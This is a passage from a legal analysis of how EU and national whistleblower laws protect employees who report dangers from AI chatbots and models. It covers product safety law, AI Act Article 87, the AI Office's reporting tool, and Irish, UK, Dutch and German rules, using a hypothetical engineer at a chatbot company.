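National laws do not always shift the burden of proof to the employer properly. The Commission found that several member states had made mistakes, for example by requiring workers to provide initial evidence that the employer acted because of the report. In one country, the reversed burden applies for only two years. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises research by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, which found that many laws copy the directive's wording without ensuring that the burden moves to the employer in practice.

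### Dangers that break no listed rule

The directive's main limit is that it does not require member states to protect a worker who reports a grave danger when none of the rules it covers has been broken. Suppose an employee finds that a free online service makes eating disorders worse, but knows that this breaks no EU law the directive covers. If the employee reports the danger anyway, the directive offers no protection, even if the evidence of harm is strong.

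The EU Whistleblower Directive sets only a minimum. Member states may protect reports on other subjects, as France does with threats to the general interest, and give whistleblowers stronger rights. They may not use the directive as a reason to weaken protection that workers already had in the areas it covers.

According to the Commission, a large majority of member states had gone beyond the minimum by 2024. Most of the extensions it describes add more laws to the list. A few countries include all breaches of EU law, and several include all breaches, or all serious breaches, of national law that may harm the public interest. These extensions help workers considerably, since workers no longer need to work out whether a rule appears in the Annex. But they still cover only breaches of law, so they do not protect a worker who reports a lawful danger.

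NEIWA wants a broader minimum that covers serious wrongdoing, including breaches of national law. This might protect warnings about dangers that break no law, depending on how legislators defined "serious wrongdoing". The Commission is evaluating the directive and could propose changes. It collected public feedback from January to April 2026 (Nowers and Terracol, 2026, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*), and Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year. Campaigners want stronger protection but are nervous about reopening the directive, because the EU's current efforts to simplify its rules for business could weaken it.

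### The chatbot engineer under the directive

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company is in a member state that provides only the directive's minimum protection. The engineer learned of the test results through work and so meets the first condition. It is harder to show that the warning falls within one of the fields the directive lists.

None of the public health laws listed in the Annex covers a chatbot that reinforces suicidal thoughts. The product safety laws might, but only if a chatbot is legally a product. If it is, the engineer has a good argument that the company is about to release an unsafe one. The engineer may have another argument under consumer protection law if the company advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests suggest the opposite, since this could be an unfair commercial practice. The engineer could also report breaches of the AI Act.

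The engineer does not have to be right about any of these laws, but must have reasonable grounds to believe that one of them applies. The report should therefore describe the test results, explain why the new version may be an unsafe product and quote any advertising that the results contradict. If the engineer writes only that the release is irresponsible, the company can more easily dismiss the report as a disagreement about a lawful business decision.

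Because the company has 300 staff, it must have its own internal reporting channel, but teenagers might already be using the new version by the time the engineer receives any feedback.

As in France, the company would have to justify the poor performance review and lost bonus, but only if the engineer's report qualified for protection. Its lawyers would probably first argue that the report did not concern a breach that the directive covers. In France the engineer could answer that a threat to the general interest is enough, but under the directive's minimum standard the case might depend on whether it was reasonable to think that a chatbot is a product.

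## Do software and AI models count as products?

The European Commission considers software, including chatbots, to be a product that must be safe, but the EU Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question. The answer matters to employees because the Whistleblower Directive protects only reports of breaches. If a chatbot is a product, a company that releases a dangerous one breaks the law, and an engineer can report the breach. Otherwise, the engineer has to find another law listed in the Directive that the release might break.

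The main law is the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, which has applied since 13 December 2024. It replaced the 2001 directive that the Whistleblower Directive still refers to.

### What the regulation requires

The regulation defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that a business supplies and consumers are meant or likely to use. The item can be free, and the business can supply it as part of a service. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by giving its chatbot away, or by describing it as a tool for professionals when teenagers foreseeably use it for homework.

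Businesses may sell or supply only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use. Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers. Any other product is dangerous. A product is not dangerous merely because the company could have made it safer or because a safer one exists, so an engineer who shows only that last year's version of an AI model gave better answers has not shown that the new version is dangerous.

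Manufacturers also have more specific duties:

- Before release, they must analyse the product's risks and draw up technical documentation, including test results where the risks make this appropriate.
- If they have reason to believe that a product already on the market is dangerous, they must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the authorities.
- If a product causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, they must notify the authorities without undue delay.

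These duties can make a report much easier to write. An engineer may be unsure whether a risk is acceptable but certain that managers left a worrying test result out of the risk analysis.

Several provisions deal with digital technology. Anyone assessing a product's safety must consider its cybersecurity and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", where the nature of the product requires this. According to the preamble, a software update may change a product so substantially that it needs a new risk assessment. But all of this could apply to physical products that contain software, such as a smart speaker or a connected doll, so it doesn't settle whether software is a product on its own.

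### Is a stand-alone chatbot an "item"?

The definition of a product does not mention software, although the drafters used the word elsewhere. They defined an "online interface" as any software, including websites and apps, and required businesses to identify who supplied "any software embedded into the product". A company could argue that the drafters would have named stand-alone software if they had wanted to cover it. Many of the duties also suit physical goods better. For example, manufacturers must put a serial number or similar identifier on the product or its packaging, and a recall is meant to get the product back from the consumer.

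The history of the regulation gives this argument some support. Project DISCO's *No, standalone software isn’t a “product”*, a technology policy blog post written during the negotiations, reported that some lawmakers were considering extending the proposal to stand-alone software. It argued that cybersecurity law and the AI Act were better suited to such rules, and asked whether software should have the same safety obligations as a fountain pen. The final definition does not expressly include stand-alone software. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the Commission's inclusion of pure software questionable given the legislative process.

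A company could also argue that its chatbot is a service, which the regulation does not cover. The user types a message, and the company's computers process it and send back an answer, much as a telephone helpline would.

On the other side, "any item" is very broad. The preamble explains that the EU cannot realistically pass a separate law for every consumer product that exists or may be developed, so a general law must fill the gaps. Excluding chatbots would leave the kind of gap the regulation was meant to close. Also, the exclusion of services does not cover products that consumers use during a service. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of exercise machines in a gym, which the regulation covers because customers operate them themselves. Chatbot users arguably operate the software in the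 same way.

The Commission has adopted the broad reading. According to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to software*, lawyers had generally assumed that the regulation covered software only as a component of a physical product. The Commission rejected that view in a Q&A in November 2024. Its guidelines, published a year later, state that a product can be tangible or intangible and that the definition covers apps and software, "including for example chatbots".

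This guidance does not bind the courts, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported before the guidance appeared that resolving the matter might take years of legal disputes.

The broad reading seems better because it fits both the wording and the purpose of the regulation, but the legislative history makes it far from certain. Even so, an employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the law applies, and an official document that names chatbots should provide them.

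#### The model behind the chatbot

An AI model is not always a consumer product, even on the Commission's reading. Suppose one company trains a model and sells access only to businesses, and another uses it to build a companion app for the public. The app is the consumer product, the company that markets it under its own name is the manufacturer, and the model is more like a component. An employee of the model's developer who finds a fault could still report that the app is unsafe, since the Whistleblower Directive also protects people who work for suppliers.

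A model that anyone can download is harder to classify. The regulation covers free products if a business supplies them in the course of a commercial activity, and hobbyists may well run the model at home. But a model that a company uses only internally is not on the market, however dangerous it is.

The regulation also focuses on the health and safety of *consumers*. That focus works well for a chatbot that harms its users, but less well for a model that helps a user make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would never have used the product. An employee worried about that danger would be unwise to rely on product safety law alone.

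### Harm to mental health

The General Product Safety Regulation also covers harm to mental health, although product safety law developed around physical hazards such as fires, poisons and sharp edges. Its preamble cites the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental well-being. The preamble also calls for safety assessments to consider the risk that digitally connected products pose to mental health, especially children's.

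Under the Commission's more specific guidelines, a product's design and foreseen use should not create risks to consumers' cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. An employee who discovers that a video game causes severe sleep loss in children could therefore report it under product safety, if not under public health. In *EU's General Product Safety Regulation* (2024), the law firm Cooley expects companies to include mental health in their risk assessments before release, where relevant, and to act if they discover a problem later.

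Concern about chatbots in particular is growing. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which the European consumer organisation produced with a legal clinic at Sciences Po, describes American lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides, as well as reports of self-harm and delusions among adults. The researchers tested three chatbots and found different problems in each. Replika, for instance, had strong guardrails but encouraged dependency. They also criticise the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems because it requires "significant harm", which often excludes psychological harm. The General Product Safety Regulation has no such threshold, so it is a useful alternative for an employee.

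Proving that a product harms mental health is still difficult. The lawsuits contain allegations. People who are already distressed may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a company could reasonably say that its users were unwell before they opened the app. Internal tests can provide better evidence than complaints, because the company can run the same conversations through two versions of a chatbot and compare the answers.

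Even then, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulation defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Suppose tests suggest that a chatbot makes a teenager's suicidal thoughts worse in one out of every 10,000 long conversations. This would be rare, but it would still happen about 100 times in every million such conversations, and it could lead to death. The company might answer that the chatbot persuades many more teenagers to seek help. The regulation provides no formula for weighing these effects, so an employee should report what the tests found without claiming more certainty than they support.

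### Medical software

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 expressly defines medical devices to include software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. An app that examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer would normally qualify. An employee who finds that the app misses cancers on dark skin can report a suspected breach of medical device law without having to argue that software is a product.

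It can be difficult to decide which software has a medical purpose. An app that offers general advice on relaxation is probably a wellness product, while one that its maker advertises as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device. Many therapy chatbots fall in between, and *Therapy Chatbots And Medtech Laws*, from the trade publication Citeline, warns developers to be careful. Because the manufacturer's stated purpose is important, an employee should pay attention to the advertising as well as the test results.

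Health products that are not medical devices can still come under general product safety law. Clifford Chance's *New EU product safety guidelines released* (2026) explains that medical devices have their own rules that regulate them fully, while some other products in the sector fall wholly or partly under the general regulation. A company that calls its therapy chatbot a "companion" may therefore avoid the medical device rules but still have to ensure it is safe.

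### AI inside a toy or a machine

A talking doll is plainly a product, and the AI inside it is part of the doll. If the doll encourages a child to climb out of a window, its manufacturer cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that only the software was defective.

Toys and machinery have their own EU safety laws, and the general regulation covers only the risks those laws leave out, as Taylor Wessing's *New guidance on the General Product Safety Regulation* (2025) explains. The Commission gives the example of electrical appliances with self-learning features. If the law on electrical safety doesn't cover those features, the general regulation does. An employee doesn't need to know which law applies to a risk, because the Whistleblower Directive covers both.

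Machinery law can also help employees raise concerns about products that are not sold to consumers. For example, an engineer may find that a factory robot's vision system sometimes fails to recognise a person kneeling in front of it. The general regulation does not apply because the robot is not a consumer product, but the engineer can report a suspected breach of the machinery rules.

Software that runs outside a device can also affect whether the device is safe. For example, anyone assessing the safety of a heater must consider the phone app that controls it. If a fault in the app can start a fire, the heater may be unsafe whether or not the app itself counts as a product.

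### Compensation is a separate matter

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product, but only for compensation claims. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software and says that software counts as a product even if people use it through the cloud. Information is not a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is no different from a passage in an e-book. The injured person could reply that the defect was in the system that produced the answer.

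The directive also covers psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. This is a much higher threshold than the Commission applies to product safety. A few weeks of poor sleep might show that an app is unsafe but would probably not support a claim for compensation.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until that date to put the directive into national law, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) notes.

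An employee can't use the Product Liability Directive in the same way as a safety law. It determines who pays after a product causes harm, but doesn't forbid a company from releasing the product. A company that sells a defective app and compensates everyone it injures has complied with the liability rules. The Annex to the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't list product liability law either. A report that warns only of future compensation claims would therefore not identify a breach that the Whistleblower Directive covers.

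The liability rules may still help an employee indirectly, because managers who are unmoved by a safety argument may listen to a lawyer who explains what the company could have to pay. The directive also somewhat supports the broad reading of "product" in safety law, because one of its aims is to keep liability law and safety law consistent. But its preamble describes software as a product "for the purposes of applying no-fault liability", so it does not settle whether software is a product under safety law.

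### Which route can the chatbot engineer use?

The engineer's best basis for a report is the General Product Safety Regulation. The company makes the chatbot available to the public, teenagers use it, and the Commission regards both chatbots and mental health risks as product safety matters. The engineer therefore has reasonable grounds to report that the company is about to release a dangerous product, even though no court has confirmed that a chatbot is one.

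The report should describe the test results, how often the problem occurred, and why teenagers are likely to have such long conversations with the chatbot. The engineer should also check whether the company included the results in its risk analysis. If managers release the new version anyway, the engineer can report that the company has failed to correct a known danger or inform the authorities. If a teenager is then seriously harmed, the company may also have a duty to report the accident to the authorities.

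Medical device law would help only if the company presents the chatbot as a way to treat or diagnose a condition such as depression. The rules on toys and machinery do not apply, because the chatbot is not part of a toy or a machine. The Product Liability Directive could help an injured teenager claim compensation, but it would not protect the engineer who reported the danger.

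## What did the AI Act add for people who work on AI?

Since 2 August 2026, people who report suspected breaches of the AI Act have been able to claim the Whistleblower Directive's protection from retaliation. They no longer need to show that a chatbot or a model is a "product". The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. It places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. But protection still depends on a suspected breach, and legislators postponed many of the act's duties weeks before they were due to apply.

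### What Article 87 changed

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Recital 172, which appears beside it in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, adds only that these people should be protected under EU law. The directive's other conditions still apply, so a worker needs reasonable grounds for the report.

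The start date mattered because some of the act's duties began earlier. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce certain risks since August 2025. An engineer who discovered in May 2026 that such a company had skipped the assessment needed another law on the directive's list to be sure of protection, even though the company may have been breaking the AI Act. An engineer who makes the same discovery today can rely on the AI Act itself.

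### How the AI Office's tool works

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reports. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use it if they have a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or to the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that this includes contractors, shareholders and board members, and gives the deadlines for each stage:

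1. The worker writes the report in any official EU language, attaches any documents and decides whether to give a name.
2. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days.
3. Within 14 working days, it tells the worker whether it is competent to handle the case.
4. Officials can ask questions through a secure inbox, and the worker can answer them while remaining anonymous.
5. The AI Office gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

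The decision on competence is needed because the AI Office does not supervise every AI system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for a system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Exceptions include AI in toys and medical devices. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. An employee of a start-up that builds an app on another company's model would therefore normally have to go to a national authority.

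Where the AI Office has jurisdiction, it can inspect a company's premises, question staff, order the company to keep data, and restrict or withdraw an AI system. These powers make it more useful to report to than an authority that can protect a whistleblower's identity but has no power over the product.

Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It requires them to identify themselves and, unlike the channel for insiders, does not accept complaints about whether developers of general-purpose models are meeting their duties. An insider's report may therefore be one of the few ways the AI Office learns of a problem in this area that the company has not disclosed.

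#### The tool accepts more than the law protects

When the AI Office's whistleblowing tool opened, the Commission invited reports of possible breaches and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes this invitation and concludes that the AI Office can assess a concern and reply even if the company has broken no law.

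The tool is open to broader concerns than Article 87, which covers only infringements, and this could mislead a worker. Someone who reports a lawful danger through the tool may get confidentiality and a reply. But if the employer finds out who made the report, the worker will need reasonable grounds to believe that a breach had occurred or was very likely in order to be protected. It would therefore be sensible to name the suspected breach in the report.

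### Why confidentiality was all it could offer at first

For the tool's first eight months, workers could use it to report confidentially, but it gave them no new legal defence against dismissal. The Commission can decide how its own officials handle a report, but setting up a reporting tool doesn't change employment law. Protection from retaliation comes from the directive and the national laws that implement it, and Article 87 did not yet apply.

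Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that workers had no legal protection against retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a potential breach of the AI Act. An engineer who gave the AI Office a confidential test report in January 2026 was therefore relying mainly on the company not finding out to avoid retaliation.

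The confidentiality safeguards look fairly strong on paper. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Initiative advised on the tool's policies, so it is not disinterested, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

#### Koch's argument about product safety

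Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued that some workers already had more protection than the Commission's warning suggested. Digital Watch Observatory's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports his point that the directive already covered product safety, which could include some concerns about AI. The Commission accepted that existing law might already protect some reports about AI, and Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes it as mentioning product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security as possible grounds.

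Koch's organisation also claimed, more boldly, that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the directive covered it from the start. This claim has some merit, because the act uses many of the methods of product law, such as checks before sale, and the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe goods from shops. But the directive identifies the product laws it covers, and Article 87 would have been largely unnecessary if the AI Act had already been one of them, so the narrower argument seems much safer.

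The question still matters for some earlier reports. A worker who made a report in early 2026 and lost their job that spring may still be in court, and may need to show that the report also concerned a breach of product safety or data protection law.

### Which duties can an insider report?

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says people can use the tool to report breaches of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. These rules apply from different dates, so a worker needs to check whether the relevant duty is in force.

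| Duty | Applies from | What an insider might report |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain manipulative or exploitative AI | 2 February 2025 | An app that exploits elderly users' confusion to make them hand over their savings |
| Risk duties for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | A developer that ignores evidence that its model helps people make biological weapons |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | A health chatbot that poses as a human nurse |
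| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | An image generator with a filter that users can easily avoid |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring and education | 2 December 2027 | Usually nothing yet under these rules |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Usually nothing yet under these rules |

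#### Prohibited practices

Violations of the AI Act's bans are the simplest to report because a company cannot comply with a ban by writing a better risk assessment. They also carry the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

The AI Act's newest ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Suppose an employee finds that the company's image generator will turn an ordinary photograph of a user's classmate into a realistic nude picture. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, selling the system is illegal if that is its purpose. It is also illegal if the result is reasonably foreseeable and users can reproduce it without significant technical changes, unless the company has reasonable and adequate safeguards. An employee who reported the problem in November 2026 might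 have had to rely on data protection or criminal law, but the same facts can now be an infringement of the AI Act.

#### The most capable general-purpose models

The duties that matter most for warnings about public health are in Article 55. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a term that covers large-scale harm from the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

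*Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers, written largely in 2025, gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate protection against attackers.

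Article 55 brings protection for reporting breaches fairly close to protection for reporting dangers. If the law requires a company to mitigate a serious danger, a worker who shows that the company has done nothing about it has also described a breach. This helps with the example of a model that gives competent assistance with a biological weapon, because Article 55, unlike general product safety law, is not limited to dangers to consumers.

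The Act still leaves gaps. A danger that affects few people is unlikely to count as systemic, however serious it is for them. The duty to mitigate a risk also leaves room for argument about how much mitigation is enough, so an engineer who thinks the safeguards are too weak has a harder case to make than one who can show the company never tested them.

#### Serious incidents

Some companies must tell the authorities when their AI causes a death, seriously harms someone's health, or does other serious harm. An insider who knows that managers have hidden such an incident can make a strong report, because it is easier to prove that a company missed a reporting deadline than that it misjudged a risk.

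Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The requirement formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

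Suppose an AI system that controls a gas network causes a fatal explosion next month, and the company that made it conceals the system's role. An employee who knew the truth might struggle to show a breach of Article 73 and would probably need to rely on other safety laws.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Article 55 requires them to do so "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the act, turns this into specific deadlines. A developer that has signed the Code must normally send the AI Office a first report within:

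- two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

The deadlines also apply if the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm, so it can't wait for proof.

### What the Code of Practice says about retaliation

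The Code's promise about whistleblowers is broader than the law in one respect and much weaker in another. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's examples of what indicates such a culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year, publishing the policy on its website, and running anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

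Another example is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information. As written, this protects workers who warn of danger from the most capable models, even if they do not identify a breach.

But these indicators are only examples, and the Code joins them with "and/or". A company with no whistleblower policy could still argue that it has a healthy risk culture because its leaders explain the safety rules clearly and its staff can challenge decisions. That argument would be harder to make after dismissing someone for contacting the AI Office. Even then, the Code does not give the worker a right to compensation or to their old job. For that, the worker needs the directive and national law, which the Code expressly leaves unaffected.

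The Code is also voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting on the Future of Life Institute's website. The chapter's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small company that makes a dangerous chatbot will usually have no reason to sign.

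Employees of companies that have signed the Code may find it most useful as a source of evidence. Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it, and assess a model's risks before release. They must also give the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on the market. An engineer can compare that report with the original test results. If a signatory releases a model without following its own safety framework, that failure could help show a breach of Article 55. It would not be conclusive evidence, because a company may comply with the Act in other ways.

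### Where the protection runs out

#### Postponed duties

The omnibus left Article 87 on schedule but delayed many of the duties whose breach workers might have used it to report. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Employers may reasonably need more time to comply when the standards are not ready. But the delay also affects employees, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply.

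Suppose that in December 2026 a data scientist finds that an AI system for allocating school places makes serious errors about disabled children, and that the company has not tested it for such errors. The high-risk rules will require those tests, but the omission does not infringe them yet. The directive does protect reports of breaches that are very likely to happen, so the data scientist might have an argument in late 2027 if the company were about to release a new system without the required tests. In December 2026, the company could say that it still had time to comply. The data scientist would do better to report a possible breach of data protection or discrimination law, if national whistleblower law covers it.

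#### Models that nobody outside the company can use

The act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, according to the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces. This is a problem for workers who want to warn of a risk before release. An engineer who learns that managers have approved a release without the required risk assessment can still argue that a breach is very likely, but that argument is harder to make about a research model with no release date.

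A company might also use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a report about risks that arise only from such use would qualify for protection. The Code supports a broad approach, since signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But this does not settle what the act requires for a model that never reaches the market, so a worker could have reasonable concerns about such a model and still have no breach to report.

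#### National laws that have not caught up

Article 87 is part of an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. But the directive it refers to works mainly through national laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to those laws.

The delay should matter little where whistleblower law covers every breach of EU law. In France, for example, Sapin II already protects reports of such breaches, so workers there do not need an amendment naming the AI Act. The risk is greater where national law copies the directive's list of fields. A worker could ask a court to interpret that law in line with Article 87, but the employer might argue that the statute does not mention AI. Before reporting, workers should check their national law or ask the authority that advises whistleblowers.

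#### Staff employed outside the EU

Many of the people who know most about the leading models work in the United States. They can use the AI Office's tool, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative says a California-based employee would not receive EU protection from retaliation, because it covers only people whose contracts are governed by EU law.

Koivula and Koch take a slightly broader view and would also include people who work in the EU under a foreign contract or abroad under an EU contract. Article 87 does not settle the matter, because it does not specify where the worker must be employed. A researcher who lives in Paris and works for an American company seems to have a good claim. A researcher in San Francisco with an American contract probably does not, even if the model is on sale in Paris and the breach concerns European users. For that researcher, anonymity may be the main protection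 the EU can offer.

### Does the chatbot engineer have an infringement to report?

The hypothetical company's decision to release the chatbot probably does not clearly infringe the AI Act, although the engineer may have enough grounds for a reasonable suspicion that it does.

The best argument relies on the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. The ban can apply if the effect is to distort someone's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which plainly includes suicide. It is harder to show that the chatbot *exploits* the teenagers' vulnerability. The test results show that it reinforces suicidal thoughts in some of them, but that might be an unintended fault. The engineer's case would be much stronger with evidence that the company designed the new version to keep lonely teenagers talking for longer and knew that this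 was making them worse.

The other duties are less likely to help the engineer. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but nothing suggests that it has failed to do so. A general chatbot is unlikely to count as a high-risk system, and the rules for those systems don't apply yet. Article 55 would matter only if the chatbot used one of the most capable general-purpose models, and its duties would fall mainly on the model's developer, which might be another company. The engineer would also have to show that the danger was systemic and that the developer had failed to assess or mitigate it.

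The engineer should therefore base the report mainly on general product safety law, add the possible breach of the AI Act, and explain which test results support each. If the company trained its own general-purpose model, the AI Office may have the power to supervise the chatbot, and the engineer could use its tool. If the company built the chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority would normally be responsible. The AI Office could take 14 working days to tell the engineer this, and the release is a week away, so it would be better to find the right authority before sending the report.

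## How do other European countries differ?

Ireland and the United Kingdom protect workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The Netherlands does the same if the danger results from improper conduct. Germany protects workers only if they suspect a breach of the law. Technology companies employ many people in all four countries, so engineers doing the same job for the same group can have quite different rights. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections for the three member states, but the UK left the EU before it had to implement the directive.

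### Ireland and the UK: a danger is enough

The British rule is older, dating from the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998, which added it to existing employment law. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect workers who reasonably believe that their information tends to show a past, present or likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The Act lists breaches of legal obligations separately, so the worker doesn't need to identify one. The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, which should be easy to show if the danger is to customers.

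Ireland adopted almost the same wording in 2014 but has no public interest test. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), an updated text of the Irish law, also makes the worker's motivation irrelevant but excludes complaints that concern only the worker, such as a quarrel with a colleague.

Neither country requires the danger to be serious or to come from a product, as the French Labour Code does, and the danger need not threaten the public at large. Suppose again that a chatbot makes a teenager's suicidal thoughts worse in one out of every 10,000 long conversations. An employer might say that a risk this small is not a danger. The worker could answer that the legal test is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, which can be true even if no particular user is likely to be hurt.

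The Irish law also requires courts to presume that a disputed disclosure qualifies for protection until someone proves otherwise. In the UK, the worker has to prove that it qualifies.

An exception in Irish law could affect people who test AI models. Workers are not protected for reporting a problem that it is their job or their employer's job to detect, unless the employer's own conduct is involved. An in-house tester who reports that managers ignored a dangerous result should be protected, because ignoring it was the employer's conduct. Protection is less clear for someone at an outside testing firm who reports the same fault in a client's model, since the firm's job is to find faults and the client is not the employer.

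Legal protection for people who report concerns as part of their professional duties is commonly weak in Europe. Nowers reports that two whistleblowing organisations scored the laws of all 27 EU member states, and this protection was the weakest area, at 14.8% compliance.

### The Netherlands: danger caused by improper conduct

The Dutch whistleblower law, the *Wet bescherming klokkenluiders*, has applied since February 2023. It covers breaches of EU law, as well as dangers to public health or people's safety that result from an improper act or omission. The public interest must be at stake, which means that the matter goes beyond personal interests and is serious, extensive or part of a pattern.

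The requirement of improper conduct puts Dutch law between Irish and German law. A worker must explain what someone did wrong, but doesn't need to name a broken rule. If a company's new sunscreen unexpectedly causes burns and managers stop selling it the same day, there is a danger but probably no improper conduct. If they read the complaints and keep selling it, there is a good argument that their conduct is improper, even if no regulation sets a deadline for withdrawing sunscreen.

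The Dutch law also covers breaches of a company's internal rules, but only if the rules impose a concrete obligation and the employer adopted them because legislation required it. This gives some protection to an employee whose company releases an AI model without following its own safety policy. A policy that the company adopted voluntarily would not count, so the employee would have to base their report on the danger itself.

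### Germany: the worker needs a breach

Germany's whistleblower law, the *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, protects reports of breaches that appear on a long list, which the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes as exhaustive. The *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), the text of the law in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, defines a breach as unlawful conduct, though this can include abusive conduct that defeats the purpose of a listed rule.

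The German law's list goes well beyond the directive's minimum. It includes every criminal offence, and every breach punishable by an administrative fine if the rule protects life, health or workers' rights. An employee who reports that a battery factory breaks the rules on protecting its own staff from fires can therefore usually rely on the German law, whereas the directive leaves such cases to other laws. The list also includes product safety, medical devices and consumer protection.

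The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which implements the AI Act in Germany, extended the country's whistleblower protections to breaches of the Act on 29 July 2026, four days before the EU's own whistleblower provision for AI began to apply. A German worker who reports such a breach therefore doesn't have to argue about whether national law covers it yet.

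Like the directive, the German law protects workers who make a reasonable mistake about whether a listed rule applies. But it excludes some information, including information that affects national security or essential state interests such as critical infrastructure. This could affect reports about AI. If an engineer discovers that a company's coding agent can break into a power station's control systems, the details that make the report convincing might also put it outside the law's protection. The European Commission has criticised member states that exclude all information related to national security, even when it concerns a field the directive covers.

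### Who is covered, where to report and what follows retaliation

| | Who is covered | Where a product or AI report could go | What can follow retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
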